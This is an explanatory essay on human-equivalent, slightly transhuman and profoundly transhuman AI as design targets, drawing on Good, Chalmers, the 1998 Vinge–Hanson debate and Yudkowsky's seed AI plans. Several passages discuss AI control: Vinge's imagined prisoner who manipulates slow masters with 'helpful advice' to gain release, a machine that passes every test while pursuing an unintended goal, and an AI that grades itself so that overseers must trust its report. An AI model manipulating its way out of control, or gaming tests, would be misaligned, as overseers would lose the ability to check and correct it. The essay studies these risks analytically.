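# Human-equivalent, slightly transhuman and profoundly transhuman AI as design targets

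## Three stages of machine intelligence and what it means to specify one

Human-equivalent, slightly transhuman and profoundly transhuman AI are three levels of capability that an artificial intelligence project can aim for. Engineers can write a plan for a machine about as capable as they are, since they can compare its work with their own at every point. It is much less clear that they can write a plan for a machine far more capable than any of them. If they cannot, the later machines have to come from another source, and the obvious candidates are the earlier machines.

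A human-equivalent AI matches competent people across most intellectual work. A slightly transhuman AI is better than the best people at most of that work, but people can still check its results with effort. A profoundly transhuman AI is so far beyond people that they cannot follow or check its reasoning; recent writers usually call this "superintelligence". The three terms are informal, and no scale defines where each stage begins.

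If a team of mathematicians asks a machine to prove a conjecture, a human-equivalent system returns a proof that the team could have written itself. A slightly transhuman system returns a proof that nobody on the team would have found, but they agree that it is right after some months of reading. A profoundly transhuman system's proof may rest on concepts that none of them can learn, leaving them unable to tell whether it is valid. In mathematics, software can partly solve this problem by checking every step of a proof written in a formal language. The team would then know that the theorem holds without knowing why. Most intellectual work, including the design of other AI systems, has no such checker. The boundaries between the stages therefore depend on the task as well as on the machine.

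### Goal, mechanism and tests

Here, a specification is an advance statement of a system's goal, its mechanism, or the tests it must pass. The goal is what the system should try to bring about. The mechanism is how it works, including its architecture, algorithms and training procedure. The tests set the performance its makers require before they accept it.

People can specify a machine that outperforms them, as chess programs show. The programmers state the goal exactly (checkmate, under the rules), write the mechanism (a search through possible moves and a way to score positions) and test the result in matches. They do not need to be able to find the moves themselves, and chess programs have beaten their own programmers for decades. But chess has an exact goal and a result that anyone can read off the board, and few of the tasks that people want from a general AI have either.

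Some researchers have tried to specify AI behaviour exactly. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that mathematical equations can define the behaviour of future AI systems before anyone builds them, and uses equations to describe harmful behaviours and propose designs that avoid them. An equation can state what a system should do and still give an engineer little idea of how to build it. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes two terms that writers often treat as synonyms: "human-like" intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, and "human-level" intelligence, which does as well as we do by any means. A project that promises human-like intelligence commits itself to a mechanism, while one that promises human-level intelligence commits itself only to a test.

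Tests become harder to write at each stage, more so than specifications of a mechanism or a goal. People can test a human-equivalent system with problems from their own work. For a slightly transhuman system, they need problems whose answers they can verify but not produce. For a profoundly transhuman one, they can use only outcomes they can score without following its reasoning, such as whether a drug works in a trial. Mechanisms are hard to specify even at the first stage, because developers who use machine learning write the network and the training procedure, but not the mechanism that training produces. A goal is easy to put into words for a machine of any ability, but it is harder to state it precisely and get the machine to pursue it. This is the problem of alignment: making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

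A design target is the capability a project sets out to build, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will exist and by when, whoever builds it. Both use the same terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists definitions from the forecasting literature, including "high-level machine intelligence", which can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and "top human-expert dominating AI", which matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. These definitions help settle whether a prediction came true, but they give an engineer at most a test, without specifying a goal or a mechanism. A stated target can also serve as marketing. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the debate over "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence" as increasingly about the roadmap of a specific product; a company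 that says superintelligence is near can market each benchmark gain as a step towards it and leave questions of audit and liability unanswered.

### Good's argument that people need design only one machine

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for planning no further than the first machine more intelligent than humans. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile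 enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, traces both the explosion argument and the need for human-friendly goals to Good's work of 1959.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, both quote the passage but stop just before the proviso about docility. This proviso adds a requirement for designers. Good wanted the machine to explain how to control it, and people have reason to trust that explanation only if the machine is already docile. Designers therefore have to make the first machine docile, and Good offered no method for doing so. Of the three things a specification can fix, he stated a test (surpass everyone at everything), sketched a mechanism, and described the goal only with the word "docile".

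Good did not claim to have a blueprint, but he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large, massively parallel artificial neural network. It would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, under instruction much like a child's, and its designers would find the right parameters by successive approximation. Ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" As Chalmers notes, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. None appeared, but a large neural network that learns partly by reinforcement is a fair description of what AI laboratories now build.

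He also expected an interim period in which people and machines working closely together would do the best intellectual work, and gave chess as his example. When such a partnership designs the next machine, the process is co-design and the participating machine is an intermediate system. Good did not develop the idea in that direction, perhaps because he thought the interval between human ability and ultraintelligence would be short. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but replied that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. Yudkowsky later claimed, on other grounds, that the human-equivalent stage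 of AI would not last.

### Chalmers's induction from one stage to the next

Good went from people to ultraintelligence in a single step, while Chalmers divided the route into stages. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. These correspond roughly to the three stages, but his bar for AI is lower than the bar for human-equivalent AI, since an average person is not a competent professional in most fields. He also defined AI++ by its distance from human intelligence, whereas the definition of profoundly transhuman AI depends on what people can check. A system could be very far ahead of us and still produce some results that we can verify.

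Chalmers's argument has three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. Each holds only "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, shortages of resources, and decisions not to build the next system. He allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Neither is brain emulation, which closely simulates a brain's internal processes, because past a certain fidelity a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution do look extendible, because a team that reaches AI by one of them can then improve the program, the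 learning algorithm or the evolutionary process. A team that builds a human-equivalent machine this way therefore already has most of the mechanism for a slightly transhuman one.

For the step from AI+ to AI++ Chalmers used mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. An AIₙ₊₁ is a system that an AIₙ creates and that exceeds its creator by at least δ. The argument then runs:

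1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every n above zero, if an AIₙ exists, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If the sequence continues without end, it reaches AI++.

The argument depends almost entirely on line 2, and specifically on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If δ is a ratio, as Chalmers suggests, and AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, then 49 generations are enough when each is 10 percent more intelligent than the last. But if the gains shrink from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, as in his own example of diminishing returns, the sequence levels off about 21 percent above its starting point, however many generations follow.

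The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which answers 26 commentaries, Chalmers pointed out that his definitions already require each step to be at least δ, so shrinking steps do not make the induction invalid. He is right, and the objection therefore casts doubt on the premise rather than the logic. Chalmers added that the extendible method has to take us only the short way from AI to AI+, because more intelligent systems would then find new methods. He also conceded that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, and regretted that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

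Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. Turing designed a computer, he wrote, while an average human designs nothing of importance. But the thesis is about products that can themselves design, and Turing's computer was not better than Turing at designing computers. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences raised the same difficulty with a parody. Teaching teachers is a form of teaching, so a "superteacher" could teach still better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubted that a teacher who is 10 percent better produces pupils who teach 10 percent better. Whether AI design differs from teaching in this respect is an empirical question.

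Yudkowsky restated the problem as one of returns on reinvestment, and borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces. If k is below one, a chain reaction dies out. In the corresponding "intelligence fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort. A million units of work yield about 14, and reinvesting those 14 barely changes the next return. If k is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. If k is well above one, a system that rewrites its own software or acquires more hardware outpaces everyone else. Because Enrico Fermi understood neutrons and uranium atoms, he was able to calculate that his 1942 Chicago pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Yudkowsky observed that nobody understands cognitive algorithms that well. A team that plans to design only the first machine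 is therefore betting on the value of k. If returns fizzle, the later stages never arrive by this route, and if they explode, there is very little time to discover an error in the first machine's goal.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivational. People may decide not to build the next system, or an AI+ may conclude that building a successor is against its interests.

Chalmers also showed that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. Let G be a capacity such as programming ability. If we can build a system with more G than we have, and a system with more G can always create systems with proportionately more G, then G grows from generation to generation. But people usually want some other capacity H, such as the ability to do science or make peace, and H grows only to the extent that it correlates with G. Chalmers considered the extent of such correlations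 an open question. This matters when choosing a design target, because developers who want a better scientist may start a process that reliably produces only better programmers.

### Why "human-equivalent" is not a single point

When a machine's capacities can grow separately, it is hard to tell when it has reached the human-equivalent stage. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist known for his work on nanotechnology, addressed this problem in his book *Beyond AI* (2007) by dividing minds into classes. A hypohuman mind is below the human range, a diahuman mind is crossing it, an epihuman mind is a little above it, and a hyperhuman mind is far above it. Two further classes describe a mind's character more than its level. Parahuman minds resemble people and can live alongside them, while allohuman minds are of comparable power but built differently. The term "diahuman" is useful here because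 people differ widely in every ability, so the human level is a range, and a machine's abilities enter and leave that range at different times.

Measurements support Hall's view. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports results from a framework that scores AI models in ten cognitive domains. Current models have a "jagged" profile, strong in reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge but weak in speed and the storage of long-term memories. An average over the ten domains would hide these differences.

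Using human ability as the standard also has problems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people vary so much in upbringing, schooling and access to tools that "the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) treats human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities that the best artificial systems have no reason to mirror, and proposes that projects aim for fast acquisition of new skills instead. Specifying which humans to compare against repairs part of the definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the median human on most cognitive tasks, and Google DeepMind's levels of AGI use percentiles of skilled adults. This sets a threshold for each ability, but a system may still reach those thresholds at different times.

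Many plans start from the human level because, as Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) explain, it is the level we can observe. They add that it is the lowest level known to have formed a civilisation and, if current predictions hold, the lowest that can engineer a new kind of intelligence. This last point makes the human level important for design, but only in the abilities needed to engineer an intelligence. By the time a system's weakest ability reaches human level, its strongest will have passed it, perhaps by a long way. If programming and AI research are among its strong abilities, the system can start work on its successor while it still falls short of people in much else. Chalmers allowed that, in principle, the recursive path to AI++ could begin with a system whose overall intelligence is far below ours, as long as it can improve itself or design something better.

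## The 1998 debate on whether anything can be said about minds beyond ours

Designers can plan a profoundly transhuman machine only if they can say something true about it beforehand. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the best-known case that they cannot, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up" along with their users, from close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that any of these routes would bring humanity to a point, which he called the Singularity, "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

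### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two ways of exceeding human intelligence. A weakly superhuman mind thinks as people do, only faster. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and expected that such a prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. At that ratio, one day for the masters is about 2,700 years for the prisoner, so they could understand any one of the prisoner's thoughts but would never have time to follow them all.

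Strong superhumanity needs a different kind of mind. Vinge imagined a dog whose mind runs enormously faster than normal, and doubted that it would ever think like a person, even after a thousand years of experience. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but thought the difference "profound". Strong superhumanity corresponds roughly to profoundly transhuman AI. Weak superhumanity is harder to classify, because people could check each of its results but might still lose track of the whole.

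Vinge gave two kinds of reason for thinking that prediction fails. The first was an analogy with evolution: animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations faster still would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals. The second concerned the minds themselves. Strongly superhuman entities would probably exchange information much faster than speech allows, and they could copy parts of one self into another or merge them with it. He thought that our notions of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds and would not fit such beings. He wrote that science fiction writers had met the problem first, when they began to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

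The analogy shows that the gap between human and post-human minds may be large, but not what humans can know about post-human minds. The second reason describes such minds, so if Vinge was right about them, people can say something about them. Critics often quoted a stronger phrase of his, that things beyond the Singularity are "completely unknowable", but it does not appear in the essay.

### What each side conceded

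In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate to test the idea. As Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied in writing, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would greatly extend human abilities. Hanson later published 15 of the posts, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

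Hal Finney, a programmer, considered the common analogy that a post-human will be to us as we are to an insect. He pointed out that insects don't understand anything, so the fair question is whether their model of the world works as well for people as for everything else. It often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, which protects them from people with nets, while lice, ants and cockroaches thrive around us. Finney concluded that we might predict some simple aspects of post-human behaviour "without coming anywhere close to truly understanding" the thoughts behind it. He therefore conceded most of what Vinge said about comprehension and denied only that our failure to understand post-humans rules out predicting them.

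Hanson conceded less, and disputed Vinge's comparison of people facing post-humans to goldfish facing people. In his written comment, he answered that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people have general language and a developed science of minds, and can apply both to minds more capable than their own. He also saw no reason why economics should stop working. Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution was the sort of knowledge that would still apply, because if post-humans compete and copy themselves, the kinds that leave more copies will become more common, whatever they think about.

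Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He fell back on what he called the mild form of his claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no greater than a human intellect and draws on extraordinarily good intuition. He also explained that by "singularity" he meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails "and some more complicated description is necessary", which does not imply that no description exists.

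In *Clarifying Timing Claims*, posted on 7 September, Hanson (1998) accepted the milder wording. He granted that future minds might think in radically different styles, and that we would find it very hard to picture our descendants' world after a billion years of progress. But he disputed Vinge's timing, which fit that progress into a few years. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress accelerated for most of the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers became vastly faster in the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might matter only above some threshold of total power. Hanson answered that even then, growth at the current rate would mean a doubling about every two years, which might be too slow for Vinge's scenario.

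On 16 September, Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He added that these claims left the form of the post-human environment entirely open. Hanson answered, "O.K. Uncle". He had hoped for a concept specific enough to analyse, and now thought Vinge meant little more than that big changes will come when superhumans do.

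Another participant, Michael Lorrey, proposed that the Singularity is a horizon that recedes as the observer becomes more intelligent. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see it that way. He preferred the word "Singularity" because he expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, so large that he doubted the same person would still be there to look back.

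Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed with Vinge that the Singularity would be fast and would overturn almost everything, but in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he was advocating neither "unknowability or Singularity-worship". He had a particular machine in mind, which he described at length in "Coding a Transhuman AI", from the same month. When Hanson asked what he based his conclusions on, if not analogies, he answered, as Hanson quoted him, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He claimed on the list that, with computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a machine of transhuman scientific ability within five years. He said the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

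Yudkowsky also made concessions. In one post, he accepted that if the Singularity came through neurological enhancement, his description of the machine and everything he inferred from it would be "totally irrelevant". This seriously limits detailed descriptions written in advance, because their conclusions depend on the mechanism they assume. He also withdrew support from one of his calculations, which Hanson had criticised. In it, human-equivalent computers take two years to double their own speed, then one year, then six months, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky said the calculation illustrated feedback and did not describe a plausible situation.

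### How much of the claim survives

Some statements about a profoundly transhuman machine deserve more belief than their denials, and nobody in the exchange defended the literal claim that "nothing can be said." The quantum theorist Michael Nielsen pointed out in his comment that physics and mathematics limit any machine. If special relativity is right, a superintelligence cannot signal faster than light, and there are problems that neither a classical nor a quantum computer can solve efficiently. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable. But such limits leave a great deal open, including what a machine would say in a message to Mars, even though we can calculate the earliest the message could arrive.

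A more defensible version of the claim is that we may lack the concepts needed to make the important predictions. Finney's example of insects supports this version, though he used it to argue the other side. A butterfly's model covers large animals that come too close. It does not cover insecticide or a farmer's decision to plough up the meadow, which can matter far more to butterflies than nets do. Finney judged the model only on the things it represents, so these omissions do not lower its score. Our correct predictions about a profoundly transhuman machine could likewise leave out whatever decides our future. Insects also acquired their models over many generations of dealing with large animals, whereas nobody has dealt with a profoundly transhuman mind. Hanson replied that new concepts could be explained to us. Perhaps they could, but a designer needs those concepts before there is a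 machine to explain them.

Yampolskiy (2019) also makes a narrower claim, to have proved that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives. Chess shows why this is plausible. If you could always predict a stronger player's next move, you could play that move yourself, and the other player would not be stronger than you. But the claim covers only individual actions, and a designer usually cares more about their outcomes.

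### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky developed this distinction ten years after the debate, in two blog posts. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. If the friend's house were in another part of the city, every turn might be different and he would be just as confident. Similarly, he could not predict the chess player Garry Kasparov's moves against a weaker player, but he could predict that Kasparov would win.

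The other post, *Expected Creative Surprises* (24 October 2008), uses a thought experiment to show that this has nothing to do with randomness. Suppose that before every move Yudkowsky writes down the probability he gives each of Kasparov's options, and a computer then picks a move at random according to those probabilities. Yudkowsky is exactly as uncertain about the computer's next move as he would be about Kasparov's. But the computer plays much worse, because it sometimes makes a terrible move that Kasparov would have avoided. If Yudkowsky gives blunders a total probability of just 2 percent at each turn, the computer gets through forty moves without one in only about 45 percent of games. The prediction that Kasparov will win therefore rests on the belief that he chooses his moves because they lead to winning.

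Chess players can put numbers on such predictions. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player leads another by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For a lead of 800, it is 0.01, and E is about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker player can expect about nine points in the first case and one in the second. Someone who had never seen a chess game could correctly predict these scores from the ratings without knowing anything about how the games would be played.

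This answers Vinge on one important point, because the gap in ability that makes the moves unpredictable also makes the result more predictable. A larger gap therefore does not always mean we know less.

### When the goal and the rating are unknown

The argument works only if the goal is known. Chess ratings predict the score between two players who are both trying to win, but not when a grandmaster lets a child win. Yudkowsky wrote that he could predict the outcome because he knew what Kasparov was trying to achieve within the confines of the chess board. The rules of chess also fix every possible outcome in advance. The example of the drive to the airport also assumes a known goal, since the passenger relies on the driver wanting to get there. If the driver secretly wants to go somewhere else, knowing the city well makes him more likely to take the passenger to the wrong place.

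Designers may not know the goal of a profoundly transhuman machine even if they stated one. A machine that does well on every test may be pursuing the goal its designers intended or may simply be trying to pass tests, and they cannot determine which from its scores alone. The machine may also revise its goal, though participants in the 1998 debate disagreed about this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that a superintelligence built without a serious mistake would keep its makers' values, so that people could predict much of the future from what those makers wanted. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky gave "moderate probability" to the possibility that a superintelligence would become certain that all goals have zero value and then do nothing. In that case, even an accurate rating of the machine's ability would not predict what it achieved.

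Elo ratings are hard to estimate from games between very unequal players. Over a hundred games, the formula predicts that a person would score one point against an opponent rated 800 points higher and a tenth of a point against one rated 1,200 points higher. The person would probably lose nearly every game to either, and could see that both were far stronger but could hardly tell which was better. The ratings of the best chess programs therefore come from games against other programs. If one program leads a person by 400 points and a second program leads the first by 400, the formula puts the second 800 points ahead of the person, even if the two have never played. Games against intermediate systems can thus measure differences in strength that games against people cannot. But the calculation assumes that one number captures strength at every level. That works reasonably well in chess, and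 nobody has shown that it works for scientific or political judgement.

Finney raised the same difficulty in the 1998 exchange. He wrote that IQ tests "run out of steam" once machines become too smart, and that the machines would then have to invent harder ones for their successors. He asked, "How can I judge an intelligence which is greater than my own?" He also asked what the machines would be getting better at, since a line of machines selected for their skill at designing machines might turn into idiot savants.

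Yudkowsky (1998) replied that an AI would improve itself one module at a time, and that modules have simple criteria, such as speed, depth of search, or whether a new chess module can beat Deep Blue, the program that had defeated Kasparov the year before. He left judgement of the whole to the AI. "The intelligence evaluates itself", he wrote, and asked when Einstein had last consulted a college dropout about his abilities. The module tests are a good partial answer, because people can run them without understanding the module. But a machine can pass all of them and still have poor judgement about what to do with its modules. If it then grades itself, people have to take its report on trust. Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it has the same weakness.

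### What is left for a designer

The mechanism of the last stage is the first thing designers can no longer specify. Yudkowsky told Finney that if people could say exactly what a superintelligence is, they could build one. As with the chess moves, anyone who can write down the full design already has the ability it is supposed to provide. Working as a group helps, and Damien Sullivan observed on the list that people build Boeing 747s even though no one person fully understands one. But each part of a 747 has an engineer who understands it, and a profoundly transhuman design might have parts that nobody does. Designers can specify the mechanism of an early machine, and perhaps the procedure by which it changes, but not the machine that results several generations later.

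Some tests remain possible. Vinge recalled his old conjecture that, after the Singularity, people could achieve any goal that they can state and whose success "can be objectively measured". Nielsen's impossible problems are exceptions. The conjecture is close to Yudkowsky's later argument, since it predicts results but leaves the method entirely to the machine. Such tests work for a vaccine but are of little use for judging a machine that runs an economy, where people disagree about what success is and may learn of a failure only years later.

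The goal is the part of a mind beyond ours that people can best describe, since they can state it without knowing anything about the machine's reasoning. Every prediction about results depends on the goal, and a mistake in it does the most harm, because a stronger machine will achieve a wrong goal more reliably. In his reply to Finney, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should at first leave its goal system alone. Once it had passed human intelligence, "we'll just have to rely on it" not to make dumb mistakes with that system. Later researchers looked for formal conditions under which a machine could trust a successor smarter than itself. Without something like that, people have to confirm the goal while they can still follow the machine's reasoning, at the human-equivalent or slightly transhuman stage.

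Hanson and Vinge ended on the question of how long those stages last. If Hanson was right, designers will have years at each stage to check the goal and write new tests, and they will see further as they go, as with Lorrey's horizon. If the last step takes between an hour and a year, as Yudkowsky expected, they will have to get the goal right in the first machine. Vinge thought a very fast transition was more likely but hoped for a slow one, in which he said it would be "a matter of life and death" to speculate about what superhumans might be like.

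## The seed AI plans of 1998 to 2002

Yudkowsky planned to reach superhuman intelligence by starting with a machine well below the human level. This machine, which he called a seed AI, would be built to understand and improve its own design. Programmers would develop it as far as they could, and it would then do more and more of the work itself. Between 1998 and 2002 he wrote four design documents for a seed AI and a timetable for building it. He described the start of the project in great detail but wrote very little about its final stages.

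### From a web page to an institute

The series began with the philosopher Max More's objection to Vinge. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 debate, More accepted that machines would reach the human level, but doubted that they would then move immediately to drastic superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection anyone had raised, because cognitive science could answer it. He tried to write down the properties of a seed AI that affected the answer, realised they needed a page of their own, and posted *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) half finished on 7 September. One of its alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", where "Power" is Vinge's fictional term for a superintelligence.

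In this design, people write the basic parts by hand. Yudkowsky called them "domdules", short for domain modules, and each handles one kind of subject matter. A world-model joins them together, and further sections deal with symbols, memory, self-awareness and goals. He credited the neuroscientist David Marr with inventing the idea. In Marr's model of vision, a program extracts features from an image in a fixed order. Each is more abstract than the last, until a flat picture becomes a three-dimensional model. Marr called the layers in between "2½-D". Yudkowsky wanted the same treatment for computer programs and wrote that the project needed "2.5D code".

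*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set a target date of 2010 for completing a seed AI, with 2005 preferable. Yudkowsky chose 2010 as the probable deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies, above all nanotechnology, and said it was not the most likely date. He thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build, so he planned for volunteers to develop the core as open-source software and for companies to build an industry on it. Their first product would be a tool that helps programmers find errors and makes software cheaper to write.

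In May 2000 Yudkowsky published a second version of the design, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000), and announced, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." The Singularity Institute, which he helped to start, followed in July. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, reported that the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first transhuman AI. Yudkowsky then added a note to the timetable declaring much of it obsolete. Under the new plan, a private team would build the seed AI in three stages, and the industry might be unnecessary. The main reason he gave was a better understanding of seed AI, which had greatly reduced his estimate of the work, but nobody had yet tested his theory in a working machine.

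By August 2001 he was working from "General Intelligence and Seed AI", or GISAI, and listing milestones for it. The last of the four documents was a book chapter that he drafted in 2002 and published in 2007. Nobody had built a seed AI by 2005 or by 2010. An editor has tagged LessWrong's online reference entry *Seed AI* for an update because it still describes the institute as trying to build one.

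The words "human-equivalent" and "transhuman" recur throughout this period. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, for example, describes the aim of AI research in its abstract as a "human-equivalent or transhuman mind". But Yudkowsky divided the route by the kind of work that remained and by who was doing it. Neither the 2001 milestones nor the 2002 chapter's discussion of superhuman AI presents human-equivalent, slightly transhuman and profoundly transhuman AI as a series. His divisions are useful to a project manager, but they do not show when people will lose the ability to check the machine's results.

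### From three billiard balls to teaching

*Milestones for GISAI*, a mailing-list post of 5 August 2001, is the most concrete of the documents (Yudkowsky, 2001). Its first milestone is that the parts work in isolation, and its second is that they all work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers choose this thought in advance, set up general machinery to produce it, and fix errors until it does. They may not write special code for that one thought, so the result is real even though nothing about it is spontaneous.

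The work then divides into three tracks, for symbols, thoughts and deliberation. On the symbols track, the programmers first write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand. The AI applies it by recalling a stored example and matching its items one to one with what it perceives. The programmers work up to "three sets of four billiard balls" and other ways of perceiving quantity, such as counting, and then write a symbol for "number". Next they delete the symbol for three and try to get the AI to form it again, first with choreography and then without. For the second attempt, they put the AI in a model world where the symbol is obvious and useful, and leave it to find the symbol on its own. After that, the AI has to get from "three billiard balls" to "three". The last and hardest step is for it to form the concept of number unaided.

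Thoughts start as fixed structures with a few blanks that the AI can fill with different symbols. They progress to simple plans and descriptions, which Yudkowsky compared to "See Spot run", and finally become as free as grammatical sentences. On the deliberation track, a mental image triggers one planned thought, then a planned sequence of thoughts, and then a real sequence. A team could work on all three tracks at once, because the later steps on each need only the first step on the others. Yudkowsky guessed, optimistically by his own account, that a machine could learn tic-tac-toe once it had real sequences of thoughts, a small set of structures with blanks, and hand-written symbols for three and four.

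These are good engineering specifications because each one describes a mechanism and implies a test. The sequence also separates what the programmers put in from what the machine does on its own. A machine that recovers its hand-written symbol for "three" after losing it passes a much harder test than one that still has the symbol. The specifications are incomplete, however. Yudkowsky said he had left out memory, the senses, and the distinction between facts and goals, along with "whole bunches of stuff".

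All of this belongs to the first stage, which Yudkowsky called the reach for general intelligence. The post's headings divide that stage into 16 milestones. In the second stage, the AI uses its intelligence to understand and modify its own design. It moves from Flare, a programming language he planned for the project, to machine code it has written itself. In the third stage, he wrote, the work begins to look "more like teaching and less like programming". The teachers tell the AI whatever they know or whatever it asks, and they bring its skills in design, cognition and "philosophy" up to the human level. This stage continues until the Singularity. Yudkowsky expected it to go faster than the first two because explaining things takes less time than programming them.

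Yudkowsky's plan has eight milestones for the concept of a number but none for acquiring philosophical skill. This is partly by design, because a machine that writes its own code needs less code from its programmers. But teaching needs tests as much as programming does, perhaps more, because a pupil may learn something the teacher didn't intend. Yudkowsky set human-level skill as the goal of the last stage but didn't specify a mechanism for reaching it or tests to measure it.

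Eliezer Yudkowsky defined a "hard takeoff" as self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. To estimate the work required, he assumed that human-style intelligence would arrive only in the third stage, after a great deal of effort. To plan for safety, he assumed that a hard takeoff could begin in the second stage or even the first, so he wanted the machine's goals, the subject of what he called Friendly AI, settled early. He himself expected takeoff to come after the AI began to think in a human style, but well before it equalled people.

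Yudkowsky wrote that he knew how to do many things that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but did not know whether they were necessary. A team could use a list of sufficient steps to reach a target, but couldn't rely on those steps as warning milestones, because a hard takeoff might happen before the team had completed them all.

### How the machine joins the design team

Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of co-design in the 2002 chapter *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which describes a mind as a system of specialised parts that depend on one another. He arranged these in five levels: code, sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts, and deliberation. Evolution produced very complex animals before it produced general intelligence, and it added deliberation last. Because programmers can plan ahead, he proposed that an AI project instead build crude versions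 of all the parts at once, enough to form "a complete but imbecilic mind". Whatever intelligence the machine had could then be used to build the rest.

He conceded a chicken-and-egg problem. Until the parts work together, the machine has no general intelligence to contribute, and when they first do, it has very little. A weak AI can understand only small parts of itself, so it will have to start by improving those parts against simple performance measures that the programmers supply.

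Suppose the programmers have written a routine that retrieves concepts from memory, and they measure how quickly it responds and how useful the concepts are. A weak AI can try thousands of small variations and keep the ones that score better, without knowing what retrieval contributes to thinking. People could do the same work, but they get bored and are far slower at simple steps, so even a weak AI adds an ability the team lacks.

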